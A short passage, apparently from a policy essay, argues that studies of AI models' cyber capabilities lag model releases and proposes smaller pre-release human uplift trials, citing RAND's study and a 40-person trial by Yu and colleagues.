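The main practical obstacle is time. The newest models in RAND's study were current in August 2025, and its first results came out nine months later. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would have grown almost fourfold in that time. Developers could avoid most of this delay by running smaller trials on models they have not yet released. Yu and colleagues tested 40 people for eight hours each and paid them 40,000 yuan in total, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. A trial of that size would be too small to detect modest gains, but it could detect one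 as large as the jump from three people to 13.
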